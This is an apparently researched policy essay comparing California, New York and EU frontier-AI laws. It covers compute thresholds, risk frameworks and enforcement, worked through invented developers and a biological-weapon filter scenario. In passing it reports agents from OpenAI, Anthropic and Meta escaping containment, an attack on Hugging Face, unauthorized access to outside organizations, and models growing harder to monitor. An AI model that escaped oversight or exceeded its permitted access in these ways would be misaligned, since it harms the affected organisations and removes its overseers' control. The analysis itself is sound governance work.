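Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the code in August 2025. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in September 2026, has 21. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The other 12 are ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

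Meta refused to sign the Code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none of them is on the September list. The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Code covers, because many signatories are small companies that may never train a model above 10^25 operations, while Meta passed that threshold with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

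### Complying without the Code

Article 55 applies to Meta, which declined to sign the Code of Practice, as well as to OpenAI, which signed it. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it doesn't get the legal certainty that signatories do.

Meta could leave out capability tiers altogether if it had a better way of deciding when a model was too dangerous. But it would have to persuade the Commission that its method was adequate, and officials will naturally compare that method with the Code. The easiest course may be to follow most of the Code without signing it and justify the differences.

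The Code is not law, even for providers that sign it. A signatory that breaks a promise in its framework loses part of its proof that it complies with Article 55, but it could still argue that it complied in another way. Under SB 53, by contrast, breaking such a promise is itself a violation.

### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model and order corrective measures. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before their release. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

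Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A fine that large might change a decision about when to release a model, while SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation probably wouldn't.

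Because of these powers, the provider's argument matters in a way that it doesn't in California. In the laboratory example, the Commission could itself test the competitor's model, conclude that a tier at 50% was far too high, and order the company to add safeguards. The company would still be the first to answer all five questions, but its answers would not necessarily be final.

### The first use of these powers

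The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in August, according to the Spanish technology blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency. A provider that gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

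By October, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their escaped agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, describes the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies by December 6 and that formal investigations could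 open that month. The Commission has not announced a fine or restricted a model under these powers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One reason is that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so OpenAI could argue that its experimental models are exempt.

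The Commission has a good reply, because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission treats everything after the start of the main training run as part of one model's lifecycle. The reply is strongest if the escaped agents were versions of a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, while the exception would be harder to dismiss if they were entirely new. If OpenAI won on this point, much of the Code's advice on testing and containment would have no legal force until a model's release, even though a model can escape during testing before then.

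### Who should define acceptable risk

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reports the legal scholar Carey's objection that the act delegates critical decisions about defining risk to private companies. Companies earn money by releasing models, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people. A company that sets its own tiers therefore has a reason to put them slightly above what its next model can do.

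CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the Code lets providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but requires them to fix the criteria in advance, so they can't easily change them just before a release. Providers can still update the framework, but they have to explain the change and send it to the AI Office, where officials will see if they raised a tier shortly after a model reached it.

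Defenders of the Code can also reply that nobody outside the companies knows enough to set the limits. The Code's preamble recognizes that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and that the science doesn't yet permit a complete assessment of some systemic risks. If the Commission had fixed a pass mark for biology tests in 2025, it might have been meaningless a year later because the tests had become too easy. Anthropic made a similar argument against SB 1047.

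This is a good reason to let providers choose the tests and propose the tiers, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much risk to accept. Measuring that a model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 27% takes technical skill, but deciding whether the public should bear the resulting risk is a judgment about other people's safety, on which an AI company has no special authority. The companies, too, may not know enough to say that a risk is acceptable.

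The AI Office should learn more over time, because several providers will send it reports on the same four risks. It could notice that one company's tier is far above everyone else's, and the Commission could eventually turn the better tiers into minimum standards. But officials need to check what they read. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and warned that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much compute a provider used and how its model scored.

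## The same developers under all four laws

Four invented companies show how differently the laws treat the same developers. Each sells its model in California, New York and the EU.

- A has $200 million in annual revenue and trained its model with 2×10^25 FLOP.
- B has $300 million in revenue and trained its model with 2×10^26 FLOP, which cost $150 million.
- C has $20 billion in revenue and trained its model with 5×10^26 FLOP.
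- D has $2 billion in revenue. It distilled a small model from another company's frontier model, using 5×10^24 FLOP.

The table treats every text as if it were in force with its original figures, including SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and the RAISE Act before and after its amendment.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
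| A | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| B | Full duties | Lighter duties | Full duties | Lighter duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| C | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| D | Probably none | Probably none | None | Probably none | Basic duties, possibly systemic-risk duties |

A has the least revenue, and only the EU regulates it. It could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, since its model used only twice the threshold compute and is probably well behind C's, but the duties would apply while it waited for an answer. A's maximum fine is €15 million, roughly 8% of its annual revenue, compared with 3% of annual revenue for C.

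B has the same duties as C under SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act, although C's revenue is 67 times B's. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, B has only the lighter duties and faces no fine for ignoring them.

Whether B has duties under the two older texts also depends on what the $150 million paid for. The table assumes it all paid for computation at market prices. If $50 million went to salaries and data, the computation cost only $100 million, and B has no duties under either text. At the chip speed used earlier for SB 1047, B's training took about 139 million chip-hours at $1.08 each. A company that did the same training when chips cost 70 cents an hour would also have no duties.

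The current California and New York laws treat all four companies alike. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the two laws have the same scope, except for two limits in New York's. The model must be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and universities doing academic research are exempt. If a New York university trained B's model for research, it would have the lighter duties under California's law but be exempt from New York's.

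### D's distilled model

D's position depends on how it distilled the other company's model. Suppose it bought a large number of that model's answers and trained a new model on them.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the computation from the original training run and from any modifications the developer makes to, in SB 53's words, "a preceding foundation model". D's total is probably just its own 5×10^24 operations, because a collection of answers isn't a model and neither law mentions the computation used to produce the answers.

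The June RAISE Act is harder to apply. Its definition of a frontier model explicitly included distilled models, according to the National Law Review, but D's model would be covered only if its training cost more than $5 million. Training cost $3.75 million at B's price of $1.08 per chip-hour, and would cost $6.9 million at $2. Even at the higher price, D would have to train about 15 such models to meet the act's separate spending requirement.

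D could also dispute that it had distilled anything. The New York State Senate defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that produces a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. D would have a decent argument that the clause didn't apply if its model was clearly weaker than the original, or was trained mainly through reinforcement learning with the original scoring its attempts.

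The clause might have mattered more to the company D copied from. In its safety protocol, that company had to consider whether people could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. At $2 per chip-hour, D's model is a frontier model, so the other company might have had to test what people could distill from its model. SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but it applied only to creating another covered model, and D's model is far too small to be one.

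D's model is well above the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so D almost certainly has the basic duties. It could avoid some of the documentation by releasing the model under a free and open-source license and publishing its weights, according to the European Commission, but it would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so A couldn't use it.

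D might also cross the 10^25 threshold without knowing it, because its total includes the computation that produced the answers it bought. Suppose the other company's model uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating a token then takes about 2×10^12 operations, so 2.5 trillion tokens add 5×10^24 operations and bring D's total to the threshold. D knows how many tokens it bought, but it may have to guess the size of the model that produced them.

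Lawyers don't agree on the EU's counting rules either. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets them as also counting the original model's computation when a company distills it, which would put D far over the threshold. That looks like a mistake for a model trained on the original model's answers, because the Commission's annex lets providers leave out the original model's training. The interpretation works better for quantization, which stores a model's existing weights less precisely to save memory.

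Suppose that the other company had published its weights, and D started from a trimmed copy of them. Under the Commission's annex, a company counts the training behind any weights it builds into its model, which would give D a total of more than 10^26 operations. But under the rule for modified models, if the original used 3×10^26 operations, D becomes the provider only if it adds more than 10^26, and it added 5×10^24. If D can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit falls to 3.3×10^24, and D becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. So D might have the heaviest EU duties or none for this model, depending on whether the trimmed copy counts as a new model and how much D can learn about the original.

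The American laws would probably still leave D alone, because it used so little computation of its own.

The European Commission could also designate D's model individually, whichever method D used. This is more likely for D than for a startup, because a company with $2 billion in revenue may well have enough business customers to count as having a high impact on the EU market.

### What C's tests found

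Only developer C has the full duties under all four laws, so its case shows what those duties require when a decision is difficult.

Suppose C starts using its new model for its own programming on January 11, 2027, and plans to release it on March 1. C's biologists report that people with some laboratory training get noticeably further toward making a biological weapon with the model than with a search engine. C adds a filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests in C's own tests, but an outside team gets past it after three weeks.

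C's safety staff estimate that without the filter, the model would have a one in 100 chance of contributing to a biological attack in its first year. With the filter, their estimates range from one in 200 to one in 10,000. Nobody at C knows whether the filter would halve the risk or cut it a hundredfold.

### What C has to write

C needs roughly the same argument under all four laws. It has to decide how much help is dangerous, show that its tests could detect that much help, and explain why the filter makes a release acceptable. The laws differ in how much of this argument C has to document.

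Under SB 1047, C would have needed a safety protocol, records of the biology tests and a senior officer's signed statement about the risks. The officer would struggle to write that statement honestly without mentioning how far apart the estimates were. The June RAISE Act required a similar protocol and records, but no signed statement.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a framework and a summary of the assessments made under it. C could write that its tests found a risk of meaningful help with biological weapons, that it had added safeguards, and that it considered them adequate under its framework. It wouldn't have to publish the range or explain why it accepted a risk of one in 200. But it couldn't say that outside experts had failed to break the filter, because that would be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk. If the outside test was part of the assessment,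 the summary should include the result.

In the EU, if C has signed the Code of Practice, it has to explain in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. That would be difficult with the lowest estimate alone, since the outside team's success is a reason to doubt that estimate. If C hasn't signed, the European Commission suggests that C compare its methods with the Code's in a "gap analysis", and warns that C may get more requests for information than a signatory would.

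### Who reads it before the release

C's internal use of the model makes its signed statement due earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the statement within 30 days of the model's first use for anything other than training, testing or legal compliance. C's programmers start using the model on January 11, so the attorney general would have the statement by February 10, almost three weeks before the release. If C had waited until March 1 to use the model, the statement would not have been due until March 31, when customers might already have had the model for a month.

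The June RAISE Act also counted internal use as deployment, so C would have had to publish a redacted protocol by January 11. The attorney general could ask for a fuller copy but had no express right under the act to see the test results, which C only had to record and keep, and so might not have learned that the tests had gone badly.

Under SB 53, the public might not learn about the risk until March 1, when C releases the model. If C sends the state its summaries of internal-use risks at the end of each quarter, the first will arrive four weeks after the release. The amended RAISE Act has much the same timetable, though New York's new office could make a rule requiring C to send its framework directly.

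The EU's AI Office would already have C's framework by March 1, but the Model Report is not due before then, and the full version might not arrive until about March 22. C might hear objections sooner, because the office encourages informal contact with providers during training.

The report may already have been due in January. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market once a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. C's programmers may have used the model to write software that runs its paid services. If the Commission considered that use essential, C's report would be seven weeks late on March 1. C could reply that its programmers would have managed without the model, which is probably true for now but will become harder to argue as AI writes more of the code.

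### Whether anyone can reject the argument

Under SB 1047, a judge could have decided that C's remaining risk was unreasonable. Suppose a biological attack would cause $20 billion in harm, and that two more months of work on the filter would cost C $30 million and remove almost all the remaining risk. If the chance of an attack in the first year is one in 200, the expected harm that year is $100 million, and a careful company would do the work. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $2 million, and C could reasonably argue that the delay wasn't worth it. A court wouldn't decide by arithmetic alone, but C's uncertainty about the probability would be central to the case.

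The judge would also consider how rigorously C had investigated the risk. An outside team had just got past the filter, and C was going ahead without finding out how easily others could do the same. That might count against C even if the true risk was low. The same question would have come up under the June RAISE Act.

SB 53 gives nobody the power to reject C's argument on its merits. Going ahead would break the law only if C had made a firm commitment in its framework, such as holding back a model until its safeguards had withstood a determined attack.

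The same is true under the amended RAISE Act, at least formally. The National Law Review predicts that New York's financial regulator will examine AI developers as intensively as it examines financial companies on cybersecurity, and will reach settlements that require developers to change how they operate. A skeptical official could put pressure on C. But the regulator can threaten a bank's license, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets it impose only small fines on an AI developer. C could refuse to improve its filter unless the state found that C had broken some other duty.

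The AI Office can reject the argument itself. It could conclude that C's threshold for dangerous help was too high, that three weeks of outside testing was too little, or that C had ignored the worst estimates. The Commission could then test the model and require C to strengthen the filter.

### What happens if C releases anyway

Suppose C releases the model on March 1 although officials have doubts, and nobody has yet been hurt.

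Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could ask a court to order C to withdraw the model. At B's price per operation, C's training cost $375 million, so a first fine could reach $37.5 million, but only if the release itself posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an attack followed, the state could also seek damages. The bill voided any terms of service that would make customers pay those damages. Courts could also hold C and its affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably.

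The June RAISE Act capped the first fine at a lower amount, $10 million, but didn't require harm or imminent danger. New York's attorney general could have sought the fine and an injunction as soon as C released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Under SB 53, the release is lawful if C followed its framework and told the truth about the risk. If C broke its framework, it can be fined at most $1 million for that violation, which is 0.005% of its revenue. The fine for a first violation of the amended RAISE Act would also be at most $1 million. Neither act gives the attorney general a way to have the model withdrawn, though an older law might.

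In the EU, the Commission could restrict or recall the model and fine C up to $600 million. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on a model complain about its provider, so a customer of C that found the filter easy to break might start the process by reporting it.

C could escape these powers by keeping the model out of Europe. It would have to clearly exclude European use, including use inside other companies' products. If a customer still put the model into a product and sold it in Europe, the European Commission would treat the customer as the provider. The model would remain available elsewhere, and a pathogen made with its help could reach Europe.

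B could get the same test results as C. Under SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act, a court could have judged both releases by the same standard. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, B could release the model after publishing a page that lists its languages and intended uses but doesn't mention biology, and B would have no framework to violate. In the EU, both A and B would still have to send the AI Office their reasons for release.

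### The five questions side by side

In the table below, "reviewable" means a court or regulator can find the developer's answer inadequate in substance and act on that finding. Checking whether a developer kept its own promises doesn't count. The EU column assumes the developer has signed the Code.

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
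| Which harms count? | Fixed by law | Fixed by law | Fixed by law | Fixed by law | Fixed by law |
| What level of capability is dangerous? | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable |
| What evidence suffices? | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable |
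| How much residual risk is acceptable? | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable |
| Who decides on release, and who can check? | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable | Set by the developer | Set by the developer and reviewable |

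The first row is slightly oversimplified, because the EU leaves providers to identify some risks themselves and SB 1047 had a catch-all for other grave harms. This makes no difference for C, because every text covers biological weapons.

Below that row the laws fall into two groups, with SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act closer to the EU's law than to the American laws that replaced them. C makes the first decision on all four remaining questions under every text, and it could reuse most of its argument with little rewriting. The laws differ much more on whether anyone may tell C that the argument isn't good enough.

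C would have less reason to do the work well under laws that don't let a court or regulator judge its quality. Two more months on the filter would cost C $30 million, and under SB 53 skipping them might cost it nothing unless an attack happened. C might do the work anyway, because its staff care about the outcome or because it fears a lawsuit after a disaster. Under the other group of laws, it would also have to consider what a judge or the AI Office would think if it skipped the work.

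The reviewable laws would still treat C's uncertainty differently. In an American civil case, the attorney general normally has to prove that a violation is more likely than not. The estimates run from one in 200 to one in 10,000, so the attorney general might struggle to show that the risk was unreasonable, and C would benefit from knowing so little about its own filter. Under the EU's Code, C has to justify the release and allow for what it doesn't know, so the same range is a reason to plan for a risk close to one in 200.

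## Whether one line picks out the right developers and can carry every duty

A threshold can catch a model well behind the frontier, as with developer A, or miss a small model copied from a leading one, as with developer D. How many real companies resemble these two depends on how many models are above each threshold and how well training compute predicts what a model can do.

### How many models are above the thresholds

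Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, searched lab announcements, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models, plus 22 that are probably, but not certainly, below the threshold. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26), have estimates above 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Epoch puts the probable range at 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so the model might not have passed the American threshold of 10^26.

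The laws regulate developers, and the 33 models come from only 12 of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, falling to 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically got about 90% of it. The ranges in the table are their 90% intervals.

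| Threshold | Epoch's list, to mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 33 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch's count was roughly on track to match the first forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. These figures leave out models that companies never announce, and they count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. But they include Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe or the United States.

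The growth matters more in Europe than in California. Under the EU's Code, a provider generally has to justify each model separately, so if half of the 77 models were on sale in Europe, the AI Office would have almost 40 justifications to read. A California framework covers a whole company, and the number of companies is growing more slowly than the number of models.

A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models steady. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far, and expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. When Grok-3 was the largest known model, the threshold would have been 4.6×10^25 FLOP. Six of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate are above that. But a very large training run by one company would raise the threshold and free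 its competitors from their duties, even though their models would be as dangerous as before.

### How well compute predicts capability

Training compute is a fairly good guide to capability among models built at about the same time. When Epoch estimated the training compute of several language models from their benchmark scores alone, the estimates differed from the known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small when comparing models whose training compute varies by a factor of a hundred or more, but large for a model near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but scored like a model that had used 1.5×10^25, which is above it.

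The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If, for illustration, it halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his executive order, would take 1.25×10^25 in October 2026 and fall below the EU threshold a year later. Epoch declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores, because a newer model probably needed less compute to achieve them.

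Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's abilities while adding little to its total training compute. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters, which used 9×10^24 operations in its main training run, is then trained on 10 million programming problems. It tries each one 16 times, writing 5,000 tokens per attempt. Generating these 8×10^11 tokens takes about 1.6×10^23 operations and training on them takes another 4.8×10^23, which together add only 7% to the total. The model might become far better at programming, and better at hacking, but at 9.6×10^24 operations it would still be below the EU threshold.

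Compute that a model uses after training doesn't count toward the thresholds. When the same model writes a 1,000-token answer, it uses about 2×10^14 operations. If a user has it make 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, it uses 10,000 times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length and try repeatedly. A model trained with 10^24 operations would be below every threshold in the four laws. This kind of use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

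Distillation further weakens the relationship, as D's model shows, and so does the kind of data a model works with. Epoch thinks the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo, from Google, probably used more than 10^25 operations, but it found no biology model above that figure. A threshold of 10^25 therefore misses every biology model Epoch found, which supports Newsom's complaint about small, specialized models.

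### What has happened since the 2024 debate

In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. Sara Hooker argued the same year that compute thresholds were shortsighted. In Ansari's account, she held that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's capability comes from how people use it.

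Hooker was right about the importance of computation during use. Soon after her paper appeared, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch can't estimate the training compute of o1 or its successor o3 from their benchmark scores, because those scores also depend on the extra computation the models do when answering.

The events of 2026 give more support to Heim and Koessler. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had escaped, and all three are on Epoch's list of developers above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold would have picked them out. This evidence is limited, because a small company whose agents escaped might not have noticed, or might have told nobody.

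The two positions also overlap. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that compute may work best as an initial filter and that lawmakers shouldn't use it alone. Ansari is quite critical of compute thresholds but still considers them a useful first check.

But a filter needs a second step, and California's law has none that the state performs. A company above SB 53's thresholds has the full duties however weak its model is, and nobody examines models below the thresholds. The EU comes closer to having a second step, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. A filter should also be set low, because a later test can exempt a harmless model but can't catch a dangerous one that nobody examined. This favors a threshold of 10^25 over 10^26, as long as the first duty is only to test the model and report the results, but the EU imposes all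 its systemic-risk duties at the first step.

### Who checks the number

Developers report their own training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States under Biden's order set up an independent technical way to check their figures.

Some of the evidence already exists in cloud providers' billing records, which show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. These records are much less help when a company owns its data centers. Nvidia's H100 chips can count their own operations, though Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

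Outsiders can also estimate compute from a model's performance, as Epoch does. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they would probably reveal the underreporting if a company reported 10^25 operations when it had used 10^26, but would not if it reported 9×10^24 when it had used 1.5×10^25. For now, enforcement largely relies on companies near the threshold to report honestly, though a company far above it would find it hard to hide how much compute it had used.

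### What makes a good threshold

Bommasani and colleagues choose a threshold based on the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to protect startups, they can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. If they worry about misuse, they can measure dangerous abilities directly, much as American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. If they worry about society depending on a product, they can count its users, as the EU does when it applies extra rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

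They then ask when a company can know the figure, how easily people can agree on a way to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. No candidate does well on all three.

| Measure | When the company knows it | Ease of measurement | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Good, except for distilled and modified models | Only with access to data center records |
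| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Depends on the price of chips | Only with access to the accounts |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Good | Yes, if auditors examine the accounts |
| Dangerous abilities | After much of the training | Poor, since experts disagree about the tests | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | Fair, but poor for open models | Partly |

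Outside checks on which companies are covered may matter most. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI hiring software that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and very few complied. Frontier developers are much easier to find than employers who use hiring software, so frontier AI laws probably won't fail that badly. New York's public list of large developers should also help.

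The report also says lawmakers should be able to replace the measure itself, not just adjust the number, as the technology changes. The EU comes closest to this, because the Commission can add benchmarks to the legal test.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid many of these problems by having the law cover the company itself. In 2025 they suggested a trigger of $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A company can lower its training total by moving computation from training to reasoning, or from a large model to a distilled one, but its research budget won't fall much. This advantage of a spending trigger has grown since 2025. Kumar and Manning assume in their forecast that 60% of AI computation in 2026 goes to something other than training models for release, including experiments and running existing models, and a compute threshold counts little of this.

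The approach also suits duties that concern the whole company. Security staff protect a network that may hold several models and the research behind them. An employee who reports a danger needs protection regardless of which model is involved. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and a rule about how companies run such environments would make sense regardless of how much compute was used to train the models.

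Revenue is a worse test than research spending for picking out companies. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, but a lab can become dangerous before it has customers. Also, if a company must pass both the compute and revenue thresholds, B avoids the full duties because its revenue is low, and D because its compute is low. If passing either threshold were enough, the duties would cover both of them, but also the carmaker with a small chatbot.

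Bommasani and colleagues' objection to company-size thresholds only partly applies to SB 53, which first applies a model-size test and then uses revenue to determine how much work the developer can afford. That is a sensible use of revenue, but too many of the law's duties depend on it. A small company may not be able to afford a compliance department, but B spent $150 million on training its model and could afford to say whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A fine that rose with revenue would also protect startups better than no fine.

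### The case for one set of duties

Certainty is the main advantage of attaching every duty to one threshold. A company planning to train a model with 2×10^26 operations knows months ahead that SB 53 will apply. Advance notice is most valuable for duties that must begin early. A thief can steal a model before anyone has tested it, so a security duty that depended on test results might start too late. Advance notice matters less for duties that begin at release, because the company has its test results by then.

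A single threshold is also easy to administer. New York's new office, which hired its first full-time employee in September, can decide whether a developer is covered by checking two numbers. It would need biologists to apply a test based on whether a model could help make a pathogen.

Supporters can add that a numerical threshold leaves little to dispute. This is true for C, which trained its own model with five times the American threshold. It is much less true for companies that modify or distill models, such as D, which could have the heaviest duties or none under the EU's counting rules. Disputes like D's will probably become more common as more companies build on each other's models.

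### The case against

Opponents object that a company that crosses the threshold goes from no duties to all of them at once. How much this matters depends on the law. B could handle most of its lighter duties in California with one part-time lawyer. If A signs the EU's Code, it has to find outside evaluators, set risk tiers, write a Model Report and secure its model against skilled attackers. That is a lot of work for a company with $200 million in revenue and a mediocre model. The change under SB 1047 would have been almost as abrupt, since the bill combined audits and liability with duties that applied before training.

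A steep jump in duties at the threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. One that had planned to use 1.1×10^26 operations could stop at 9.9×10^25, and few users would notice the difference. C would have to cut its training compute by 80% and would lose its place at the frontier. Gaming the threshold therefore mostly exempts companies that are barely over it, whose models tend to be the least capable of those covered, so the loss to public safety is probably small. In California, such a company would also gain very little, because the duties just above the compute threshold are light.

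Epoch's list shows no obvious sign that developers kept training compute just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Six of its 25 numerical estimates fall just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25. But developers trained all of these models before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and some of the 22 uncertain models may fall just below the threshold.

The objection that very different models get the same duties is more serious, although most of the laws let the required work vary with the danger. Reasonable care under SB 1047 would have required more of a developer whose model could design a virus. The EU's Code exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" from outside evaluation, and expects more frequent updates for the most capable ones. Under SB 53, though, the developer decides how much more work a dangerous model requires. The law's deadlines, maximum fine and required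 reports are the same for a large developer's harmless chatbot as for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity.

Different triggers could suit different duties better:

| Duty | What could trigger it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft | Planned training compute | The danger begins before testing |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Training compute, with a low threshold | Someone has to look before anyone knows the danger |
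| Add strong safeguards or delay release | Test results | Size alone doesn't show that a model needs them |
| Monitor agents inside the company | What the agents can reach, and how many are running | They can cause harm before release, whatever their training total |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Any serious AI development | The cost is low even for a small company |

This would reduce certainty somewhat, and the third row brings back the worry that companies won't look for abilities that would trigger new duties. The second row is meant to address that. If a company above the compute threshold must test its model and an outsider checks how hard it tried, it can't avoid the safeguards by choosing not to find out what the model can do. Without the outside check, separate triggers could work worse than a single one.

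### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would add duties or powers that depend on danger. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of "the most powerful AI systems" to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). SB 1047 contained a similar shutdown duty. Such a duty would help a company that knows its agents have escaped, but in July OpenAI learned about its own escaped agents from their victim.

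A draft Senate bill goes further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators were still negotiating it in September. If the duty of care worked as it would have under SB 1047, a court could again ask whether C should have spent two more months on its filter.

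Anthropic was privately circulating its own draft bill in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

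Anthropic's draft ties its strongest power, stopping a release, to danger instead of size, which is the right kind of trigger. But the required level of danger is very high. A judge might find C's risk of contributing to a biological attack unreasonable but would have trouble calling it imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, someone might already have instructions for an attack.

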